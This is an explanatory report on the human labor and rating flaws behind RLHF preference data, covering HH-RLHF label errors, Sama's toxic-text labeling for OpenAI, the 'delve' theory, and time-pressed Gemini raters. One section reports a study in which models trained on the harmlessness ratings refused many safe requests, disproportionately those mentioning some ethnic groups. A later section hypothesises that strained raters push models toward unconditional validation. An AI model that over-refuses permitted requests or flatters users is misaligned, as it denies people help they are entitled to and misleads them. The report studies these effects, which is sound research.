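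None of these methods is good at finding mistakes like the broken links. A reward model trained on the dataset learns the preferences of most of the workers. If most of them preferred answers with dead links, the model will too, and its ratings will conflict with those of the few workers who clicked the links. Reversing those workers' labels could then turn correct ratings into wrong ones. GPT-4 and Gemini don't have this weakness, but an AI judge that only reads the two answers can't tell whether a link works either.

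Liu, Yi and colleagues also hired three postgraduates to judge answers from newly trained models rather than the labels in the dataset. They paid $0.05 per item and expected each item to take about 20 seconds, or $9 an hour. A person can read two short replies in that time but can hardly look anything up. The postgraduates evaluating the effects of bad ratings therefore had no more time to check facts than many of the workers who produce such ratings.

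### The harmlessness ratings

The fullest audit by human readers covers red teaming. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations that ended in a "chosen" answer, a tenth of the total. The model refused the harmful request or explained what was wrong with it in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless because the model had misunderstood the question, repeated it or produced gibberish. In the remaining 43.7%, the answer was harmful.

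Most of these labels needn't be errors. A worker shown two harmful answers could correctly identify the worse one, and the other became the "chosen" answer by default. The problem was the task's design, as Bai and colleagues had partly recognized. They wrote that their models learned from the ratings what to avoid but rarely got an example of a good reply to a harmful request, and they advised others to have workers pick the better answer.

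Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on the data. GPT-2 almost never refused a request when trained on the helpfulness ratings alone. With the harmlessness ratings added, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones, and the word "sorry" appeared in a fifth of its answers. It refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. Workers trying to provoke the model had often brought up ethnic and religious minorities, so the model probably learned to treat the mention of some groups as a sign that a request was unsafe. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained such identity terms, refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%.

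### What has replaced the dataset

Developers now leave many such comparisons to AI models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced later in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model judges answers by them. Coyne describes AI feedback as a major trend that matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks in early studies. Anthropic still uses human ratings, according to its 2026 system card.

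Researchers outside the companies can also use newer public datasets, some of which have similar faults. In HelpSteer2, for example, people graded answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Song and colleagues found invented citations and wrong calendar dates in some of the answers with top marks. They suggest that raters may favor fluent, well-formatted answers even when the content is made up.

HH-RLHF is now used mainly in research. By late 2024 people had used it to train more than 200 models, and most of the influential papers that Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed treated it as a benchmark for training methods or as background. Song and colleagues were still using it in July 2026, when they asked three recent models to choose between the answers in its test pairs. On the 38 pairs where all three AI judges had found the label wrong, the models chose the answer labeled as worse 87–95% of the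 time, and the benchmark scores each of those choices as a mistake.

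## Low-wage data workers in Kenya and the vocabulary of chatbots

The best-known data workers in AI are the Kenyans who read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. They worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company, labeling toxic text so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognize it. Discussions of RLHF often cite them, though the project that made them known did not involve preference rating.

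### Labeling toxic text for OpenAI

Leila Janah founded Sama in San Francisco in 2008 to bring digital work to people in poor countries. It began as a nonprofit, became a business in 2019, and labeled data for companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. In January 2023, TIME published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which reconstructed Sama's work for OpenAI from hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

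Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages. About three dozen workers labeled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labeled examples to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before they reached the user. The labels also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from training data. A wrong label could make the detector block a harmless story or miss a harmful one.

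Some labels required judgment. One worker read a story in which a character is raped but later appears to consent, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The documents contain no reply.

The workers and Sama disagree about the conditions:

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32–$1.44 for junior labelers, up to $2 for those who checked their work | $1.46–$3.74 |
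| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Group and individual sessions, available at any time |

A worker has two to four minutes per passage at 150 to 250 passages per shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people take about four minutes just to read 1,000 words.

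OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling. All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. Richard Mathenge, who also worked on the project, later told TIME that he and his colleagues "were dealing with serious trauma".

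Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun collecting violent and sexual images for a separate OpenAI project, and said OpenAI's instructions turned out to include illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Four workers said their managers told them the cancellation was because of an earlier TIME article about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Most of the team moved to work that didn't include the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for handling explicit material, in addition to a basic salary of $170. The rest lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the project "was a way to provide for our families".

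### Was the pay low?

A junior labeler at Sama took home about a tenth of the $15 an hour that NBC reported for a US contractor on ChatGPT, although the jobs differed and the US figure is presumably before tax.

Whether the pay was low by Kenyan standards is less clear. Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage (Associated Press, 2026). *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) cites a study that puts pay at Sama's Nairobi center at about $301 a month, roughly 2.5 times the minimum. Yet Perrigo points out that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than a junior labeler on the OpenAI project took home. At that rate, a receptionist who worked 22 nine-hour shifts in a month would also make $301. These comparisons can all be accurate because Kenya has no single minimum wage.

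A better test is to compare the earnings of Sama's workers with what they would have earned otherwise. The study Vota cites, by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. The researchers randomly assigned them to training plus a referral for a job at Sama, training alone, or neither. Those with the referral earned 37% more per month than those with neither (60% more among women), and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Training alone brought no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years.

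So a job at Sama seems to have been considerably better than most applicants could find elsewhere. But the study covered Sama's Nairobi center as a whole, not the OpenAI team, so it doesn't settle whether the pay was fair for reading about child abuse.

### The end of Sama

Meta, Facebook's parent company, hired Sama in 2017 and became its most important client in Nairobi. Besides labeling data, Sama's staff moderated Facebook posts. In 2019, Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a moderator who was trying to organize a union. Sama says it fired him for bullying. Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022, and some 200 former moderators went to court in 2023 over low pay, long hours and poor psychological support. They are seeking $1.6 billion.

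In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all language work to focus on images and video, and would cut about 200 jobs. Its staff still saw disturbing material. Swedish and Kenyan journalists reported in 2026 that they were labeling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, including people in bathrooms, people having sex, and bank card details. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) adds that Kenya's data protection office confirmed on March 31 that it was investigating.

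On April 16, 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended its contract with the company. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama had tried to save the jobs by persuading Meta to change its mind, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). On November 9, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) that Sama was closing and selling its assets.

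Vota, who in 2011 promoted this kind of outsourcing as a way out of poverty, thinks its funders overlooked the risk of depending on one client. Atkin and Schoar found that people still reported higher earnings after leaving Sama, but they left one at a time, while Sama was hiring. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month.

### Preference rating in low-wage countries

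Other people in low-wage countries did rate chatbots' answers. Some of the clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's two surveys of its raters, many of whom were Filipino or Bangladeshi and most of whom were graduates. But the teams were small and carefully managed, and OpenAI didn't publish what it paid in each country.

Scale AI, one of the vendors for InstructGPT, has also recruited workers through Remotasks, a platform it owns. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed Remotasks workers in the Philippines, who complained of low and unreliable pay. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* quotes one of them, Paul, who knew the budget was big but said, "None of that is trickling down to us." Remotasks workers labeled images for self-driving cars as well as working on text, so these complaints aren't specifically about preference rating.

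Some workers struggle to get any tasks. A Pulitzer Center project analyzed thousands of job postings from Mindrift, a platform that recruits people in Africa and elsewhere to help train language models. The reporters concluded that Mindrift hires far more people than it has work for, because a large workforce helps it win contracts with technology companies. Workers it accepts can therefore earn little or nothing.

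### The "delve" theory

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that he had become suspicious of a business proposal because it contained the word "delve", which ChatGPT was known to overuse. Many Nigerians replied angrily that the word is ordinary in their English. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) recounts the dispute and notes that some people came to accept Nigerian English as the explanation for chatbots' overuse of the word.

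A main source of this explanation is a Guardian column from April 2024, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Hern, 2024). Hern argued that AI companies outsource feedback to English-speaking countries where labor is cheap, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US. On this account, the chatbot picked up the workers' own English from the text they wrote and approved.

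The theory holds only if the raters or writers spoke such a variety of English. Sama's project for OpenAI can't explain the vocabulary, because labeling a passage as hate speech doesn't give a chatbot any new words. The InstructGPT survey also offers little support, since only one respondent was Zimbabwean and none were Nigerian or Kenyan. However, only about half the team answered, and OpenAI may have used other people for ChatGPT.

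In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024, and "underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45. They identified 21 words with similar rises that had no obvious cause and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did. Almost all of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, but much more slowly.

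Juzek and Ward also looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. This is evidence against Hern's theory, but it is weak evidence in the case of "delve", because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. In the 2020 abstracts, all forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words. A variety that used the word five times as often would have only about five examples in the corpus, too few to conclude much. A convincing test would need a much larger collection of formal Nigerian writing.

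### Do raters prefer these words?

A more general claim is that raters may prefer answers with such words whatever dialect they speak. Raters who only choose between two answers can make "delve" more frequent only by choosing answers in which the model has already used it, whereas people who write example answers can introduce their own vocabulary directly.

Comparisons of models before and after this training fit the general claim. In their first paper, Juzek and Ward measured how predictable abstracts by human scientists and by ChatGPT were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were about 1% less predictable than the human ones to the version without fine-tuning or RLHF, but about 16% more predictable to the version with both.

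*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares word use in two versions of Llama 3.2, a base version and one trained with human feedback. Juzek and Ward gave both versions the first halves of nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had them continue the text. The trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and the verb "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. Of 32 words that researchers had previously described as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the trained version. Human feedback was not the only difference between the versions, since the trained one had also learned from example answers, but Juzek and Ward consider it the most plausible cause.

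They also ran two experiments with human raters. The first, in the 2024 paper, recruited 201 people from India through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. ChatGPT wrote pairs of abstracts describing the same research, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Half of the pairs had "delve" in the first sentence of one abstract. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the "delve" pairs, they chose the version without it about 58% of the time. By 2024, many participants may have come to associate "delve" with chatbots, which wasn't true of people rating answers in 2022. Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may also have made some of the abstracts worse.

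The second experiment, in the 2025 paper, avoided both problems. Juzek and Ward had Llama write hundreds of versions of each abstract without specifying which words to use. They discarded every version containing any of the 21 words, including "delve", and scored the rest by how many *other* words favored by the trained Llama they contained. They then chose 30 pairs in which the two versions were similar in length but had very different scores. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and paid them about $15 an hour. After they removed people who failed attention checks, rushed or didn't finish, 213 participants and 4,039 choices remained.

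Participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each participant made about 19 of them. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tested whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

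If the preference is real, it can matter even if it is small. A 52.4% win rate gives a learned lead of about 0.10. In the simplified model of training from the first section, with β set to 10, a chatbot that started by writing both versions equally often would end up writing the favored one 72% of the time.

Neither experiment tested whether the raters' dialect was responsible. No British or American group rated the same pairs, and the second experiment did not include the word "delve". Juzek and Ward say that age, location, dialect or the task itself could explain the preference. They suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, which would affect hurried raters in any country. They also cite Perrigo's article as evidence that companies recruit raters in the Global South, but the workers it describes were labeling text for a filter.

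The theory that chatbots' use of "delve" comes from African English remains a guess. There is better evidence that training done after the base model is built makes chatbots overuse certain words, though it isn't clear how much of this overuse comes from raters' choices.

### Could strain on raters bias their choices?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper from September 2026, proposes another way that working conditions could affect chatbots. It suggests that raters who spend long periods under stress or reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. If someone writes that their partner has left them, a rested rater might choose an answer that acknowledges the pain and then suggests calling a friend, while an exhausted rater might choose several paragraphs that only offer comfort.

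Strain could affect the ratings if workers compare chatbot answers after labeling violent text earlier in the day, or if the comparisons themselves involve suicide, abuse or other distressing subjects.

The paper gives an invented example in which strain affects 20% of ratings and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win each of them. The comforting answer's overall share of wins then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. The reward model learns to score the comforting answer 0.12 higher, and later training can amplify that lead.

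Raters at one vendor may also share schedules, managers and distressing material, so their judgments may be correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less reliable but doesn't increase the bias.

This is still a hypothesis. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, like the work at Sama, and little of it concerns people who compare answers. It isn't known whether the Sama workers who left the OpenAI project ever rated a chatbot. The most direct test would check whether individual raters increasingly favor answers that validate the user as they see more distressing material, but it would need companies' private records. An experiment could also have people rate the same answers under stressful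 and neutral conditions, though deliberately distressing participants raises ethical problems.

The paper instead plans a pilot study to check whether its measures of comforting language work, using 200 prompts and three public versions of one model. The pilot has no results yet, and it can't show whether strain biases human raters, partly because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings used to train the study's models.

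## Google's Gemini raters: minutes per task and questions beyond their knowledge

Some of the best public evidence on how long raters have to check facts comes from people who rate answers for Google, several of whom have described their deadlines to journalists or to Congress. They rate answers from Gemini, the chatbot Google called Bard until February 2024, and from AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. They work for vendors such as Appen, Accenture, GlobalLogic and Telus, not directly for Google.

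### Appen and the letter to Congress

Ed Stackhouse, a rater in North Carolina, had rated Google's products through Appen for about ten years when chatbot answers began to appear among the tasks in early 2023. In May he wrote to Congress that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), which his union released that September, he says raters often got two or three minutes for a task that takes ten minutes to verify. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) also quotes him on getting two minutes for something that would take 15. He earned $14.50 an hour, less than his daughter made at a fast-food restaurant.

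According to Stackhouse, an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Raters could hand back tasks that didn't allow enough time, but handing back too many could also get them locked out. Google denied that an AI flagged raters for exceeding time targets and said that Appen handled performance reviews.

Other contractors gave similar accounts in a Bloomberg report by Alba (2023), *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Pay started at $14 an hour, and documents that workers shared with Bloomberg showed deadlines as short as three minutes. Workers without special expertise assessed answers about subjects from medication doses to state laws. One example in their instructions concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

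The instructions also told raters to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and said they didn't need to perform "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In a sample answer about Michael Jackson, the chatbot dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called the mistake minor for someone who only wants to know who Michael Jackson is. That is reasonable for a single answer about a singer, but if raters apply the same standard to thousands of answers, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to penalize wrong numbers only slightly, even in answers about drug doses.

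Google told Bloomberg that some workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. But the guidelines also included making sure answers didn't contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", so at least some raters had to judge accuracy within the time limit.

In June 2023 Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues, soon after offering staff bonuses to work longer hours on AI. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organize, and Appen reinstated them before the end of the month. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google and its vendors, named Google and Appen as joint employers in the charges.

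That September, eight members of Congress sent a letter asking Google and eight other companies whether they had a process to ensure that raters get enough time per task for the product to be accurate (Office of Senator Markey, 2023). A later workers' letter, Turkopticon's *AI Worker Letter to Schumer*, complained that the companies had not adequately answered the lawmakers' questions. Appen told investors in January 2024 that Google was ending its contract.

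### GlobalLogic's generalists and super raters

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, had long employed "generalist raters" to assess Google's search results. In 2023 it began hiring "super raters" for Google's AI products. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25, had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him on LinkedIn. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that by that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and had brought in staffing agencies to find more. It had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 in May, after a round of layoffs. A union organizer estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten vendors.

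Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. They include teachers, as well as writers and other creative professionals. Fraizer reports that they do the same kind of work as the generalists, so the title seems to reflect their level of education rather than whether they rate answers in the field they studied. A former teacher with a master's degree may be very good at judging whether an explanation is clear but not know whether a legal answer is correct.

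Reports of their pay differ. The Guardian reported starting wages of $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters in September 2025, and Fraizer gave $16 and $20 a few months earlier. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarizes a Wired investigation, the first full-time super raters earned $28–32, while those whom GlobalLogic later hired through other companies earned $18–22, so some super raters earned only slightly more than a generalist. Fraizer likewise found that agency workers made about two thirds as much as their colleagues.

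### The rule against skipping

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip prompts that were far outside their expertise. Google then changed the rule, as TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported from internal guidance. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions:

| | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Old | Raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" should "please skip this task" |
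| New | "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" |

The new rule required raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of the information or involved harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

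A Google spokesperson replied that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters who don't know a subject can still give useful feedback on things like formatting. That is true if the rating form scores formatting separately from accuracy and Google uses only the scores each rater was competent to give. But when raters make a single overall choice between two answers, a vote for one because of its clear headings also counts in favor of whatever it says about drug doses.

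Like OpenAI's advice to skip unfamiliar tasks, the old rule relied on raters noticing their own ignorance. Take the invented raters from the first section, who choose the correct answer 95% of the time if they can check the facts and 35% if they can't, and suppose one in ten knows the subject of a prompt. If nobody skips, the correct answer gets 41% of the ratings. If half of those who can't check skip, it gets 46%, and the reward model still learns to prefer the wrong answer. The correct answer gets a majority only if more than two thirds of them skip. The old rule therefore worked well for questions that obviously require training, such as a page of computer code, but less well for a medical answer that any educated person can read and find convincing.

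Google may also have restricted skipping to keep hard questions in the ratings, though it didn't give this reason. Raters under time pressure may skip hard prompts because they take longer, which would leave too many easy ones. Sending hard prompts to specialists would keep those prompts in the ratings without asking raters to judge answers beyond their knowledge, but it costs more and takes longer.

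Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released that week that tests whether a model's answer is faithful to a document supplied with the question. The benchmark can't replace a knowledgeable rater when the model answers from memory.

### What a timer allows

The Guardian interviewed GlobalLogic raters for an investigation published in September 2025. One started with 30 minutes per task but later had only 15 to read, check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each. Another had to work on chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes her as saying she imagined someone in a car who had just learned of the diagnosis and was "googling what I'm editing".

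A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, so two 500-word answers take a little over four minutes to read. If they contain 20 factual claims between them, the time left for each depends on how many the rater needs to look up:

| Time limit | Left after reading | Per claim, checking all 20 | Per claim, checking 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Nothing; 280 words still unread | – | – |
| 5 minutes | 50 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
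| 15 minutes | 10 min 50 s | 32 seconds | 2 min 10 s |
| 30 minutes | 25 min 50 s | 78 seconds | 5 min 10 s |

Because the reading takes the same time either way, halving the limit from 30 to 15 minutes cuts the time for checking by 58%.

These estimates allow no time for thinking about the prompt or filling in the form. But raters already know some facts, and can sometimes stop checking once they find a serious error. The three-minute tasks of 2023 may also have had shorter answers. Reading two 150-word answers would take 75 seconds, leaving 105 seconds for everything else.

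Thirty-two seconds is enough time to confirm a film's release date but not to assess a claim about chemotherapy, which a non-expert might not manage even in five minutes. More time helps most when the rater knows what to look for. For example, the right drugs for bladder cancer depend on the stage of the tumor and on whether the patient's kidneys can tolerate cisplatin, a standard treatment. A rater could confirm that every drug in an answer exists and treats bladder cancer without noticing that the answer doesn't address kidney function.

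For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed four people as they compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions. Choosing the better answer alone took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, after the researchers removed outliers to reduce the effect of breaks. The annotators had the document that the answers drew on in front of them, so this figure includes little or no searching for sources. Subtracting it from a 15-minute limit leaves about eight minutes, or 24 seconds for each of 20 claims. A three-minute limit is less than half the average comparison time.

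Even at this pace, the annotators agreed only moderately. Their kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If answers A and B each won half the time, the annotators agreed about 74% of the time, close to the 73% for InstructGPT's raters. The questions were deliberately demanding, and ordinary prompts may take less time, but the measured pace makes Stackhouse's estimate of ten minutes for a task that includes verification look realistic.

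### Settling disagreements

Some GlobalLogic raters also had to attend consensus meetings, where two raters who had judged a task differently defended their choices and tried to agree on one rating. Workers told the Guardian that the more forceful person sometimes got the other to give in.

Discussion can improve ratings if the person who knows more persuades the other, but it can also make poor ratings look reliable. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, so they agree on 58% of comparisons. If they discuss the rest and the more forceful one always wins, the agreement rate rises to 100%, but the final ratings are still right only 70% of the time unless forceful people are right more often. If the rater who is right wins four out of five of these arguments, accuracy rises to 83%. The agreement rate is 100% in both cases, so a developer who sees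 only the final ratings can't tell them apart.

The accuracy scores GlobalLogic used to judge its workers have a similar problem. Fraizer reports that content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy while the company discouraged them from asking each other many questions. Careful people often agree on only about three quarters of preference comparisons, so a target that high would make sense for preference ratings only if it measured accuracy on easy control questions or agreement after discussion. It would also give raters a reason to guess their reviewer's choice instead of reporting their own judgment.

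### A survey of US data workers

These accounts come from a few people, most of them critical of their employers. The broadest evidence on whether others have had similar experiences is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

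TechEquity and AWU-CWA, which ran the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, both campaign for these workers. They tested the questions on union members, then distributed the survey through social media and workers' networks. Respondents read in the introduction that one aim was to support organizations that "build worker power". People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages can't be generalized to all US raters. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and included search raters, writers and content moderators as well as people who compare chatbot answers.

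The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 for a full year. The median was $14.60 for part-time employees, the largest group, and $21 for full-time employees. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents received pay for that time.

About 69% had a target time for each task, called an average estimated time. More than half of this group said the target was often too short to do the work accurately. A third passed on or skipped tasks every week because they lacked time. One worker at Digitive, an agency that supplies staff to GlobalLogic for Google projects, spent all day checking facts with five minutes per task and felt "like a factory worker for knowledge".

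A worker at Telus said that raters reviewing YouTube videos weren't paid for time beyond the estimate for each task. Someone on $14 an hour who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task therefore earns $7 an hour, which is below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Careful raters earn less per hour on the tasks that need the most checking. The same rule would create the same incentive for raters comparing chatbot answers.

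Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted in the report that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes instead of researching for an hour. Gemini will find some errors, particularly if it searches the web. But if it wrote the answer under review, it may repeat the same mistake when checking it, and the rater will take this as confirmation.

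In the report, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they got tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. This is a better measure of a routine problem than the report's figure of 87% who regularly got such tasks. The 87% counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37% who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. In a separate question, 15% called their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective.

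The interviews suggest that vendors also wasted expertise they had. One worker with a PhD said recruiters had wanted specialists in particular areas of biology, but apart from one task, people with and without advanced degrees did the same work. A rater in Arkansas who worked for GlobalLogic through an agency was assessing medical answers. One answer recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by certain psychiatric drugs, which the rater called "completely false". But a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology concluded that ginkgo extract probably does improve the condition. Gemini may have overstated the case, but marking the whole claim as false also teaches the model something wrong, and raters need medical knowledge to avoid that mistake.

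The survey is good evidence that workers at several vendors, not only the Appen workers who spoke out in 2023, face short deadlines and inadequate training. It can't show how common these problems are, or how often they led to wrong ratings, because nobody compared the respondents' work with checked answers.

### The dismissals of 2025

In January 2025 Levario and other union members circulated a survey about pay and conditions on GlobalLogic's internal social channels. Two weeks later the company banned use of these channels during working hours. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi in February, and GlobalLogic dismissed him soon afterward for violating the new policy. The union took the case to the NLRB, alleging that the company had illegally stopped workers from discussing their wages, as Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay,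 complaint alleges*. GlobalLogic fired a second organizer, Michael Bailey, who also complained to the board. By May the NLRB had too few members to decide cases because President Trump had removed one.

More than 200 further contractors lost their jobs that August, in at least two rounds. Many were super raters with master's degrees or PhDs, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, a wire story based on Wired's reporting. Lauzon, who was among those laid off, learned by email on August 15. When he asked why, he was told it was a "ramp-down on the project". Workers suspected retaliation for their union activity, but they also feared that GlobalLogic was replacing them with cheaper raters or with AI. A Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating tasks that were "about rating AI tasks". Such ratings would be useful for training an AI judge, but they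 don't explain why GlobalLogic dismissed these particular people.

The restrictions on talking may also have affected the ratings. InstructGPT's raters could discuss difficult cases with the developer, but Google's contractors told Bloomberg in 2023 that they could reach Google only through a comments field on each task. They depended on colleagues for help with unclear instructions, and GlobalLogic then made it harder to ask for that help.

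When asked about pay and dismissals, Google said that the raters work for GlobalLogic, Hitachi or their subcontractors, and that those companies are responsible for working conditions. It added in 2025 that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. Whether Google shares legal responsibility for its contractors is unsettled. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of another group of contractors, but Fraizer reports that a court nullified the decision in April.

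### Google's reply

Google has also disputed that the ratings shape its models, telling the Guardian in September 2025 that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". It said the ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that suppliers employ the quality raters and assign them temporarily to give external feedback on its products. Google had told Engadget much the same in December 2024, adding that raters assess style and format as well as content.

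Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models", although the ratings didn't directly affect the models' output and were far from the only way it promoted accuracy. In the later statements, Google mentioned measuring the models but not improving them.

The word "directly" in Google's statement leaves unclear how the company uses GlobalLogic's ratings. Ratings normally affect a chatbot only through a reward model, so the statement would be literally true even if Google used every one of them for RLHF. It would also be true if Google used them only for evaluation, which is how it has long described the work of its search raters.

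The workers' accounts suggest that at least some of their work went into training. Levario graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Accenture's workers wrote poems and other responses for Bard. A rewritten answer is of limited use for measuring a system, but it is useful as an example for the chatbot to imitate. However, raters know less about how their work was used than about the work itself, and those who spoke to Bloomberg said they had no idea where their feedback went.

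Google's technical reports confirm that it trains on human preferences. The 2023 report on the first Gemini models describes training a reward model on human feedback and using it for reinforcement learning. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 still lists human preference data among the training material, though it focuses more on rewards from automatic checks and other models. Neither report names the vendors that supplied the preferences. Google has also bought rating work from Scale AI, so it could have trained on other workers' ratings and used GlobalLogic's mainly for testing.

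Google most likely used these workers for both purposes, in proportions it hasn't disclosed. Even ratings used only for evaluation can influence which version of Gemini reaches the public.

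## Careless and chatbot-written work on Mechanical Turk and Scale AI

GlobalLogic could interview its raters, train them and call them into meetings. Online platforms recruit far more people, often without speaking to any of them, so they have to judge from the submitted work whether someone did the task carefully, clicked at random or copied the answer from a chatbot. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and the vendor Scale AI both had serious trouble with this.

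### Chatbot use on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, originally to help label products on its own website. According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, the service had more than 500,000 workers at its peak, who typically earned a few cents per task. At five cents, a worker has to finish a task every 12 seconds to make $15 an hour. Some customers paid more, including university researchers and Anthropic, which found many of its first raters there.

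*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a chatbot for a writing task. The task was to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words. The researchers, from the Swiss university EPFL, paid $1 per summary and expected each to take four minutes. They received 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

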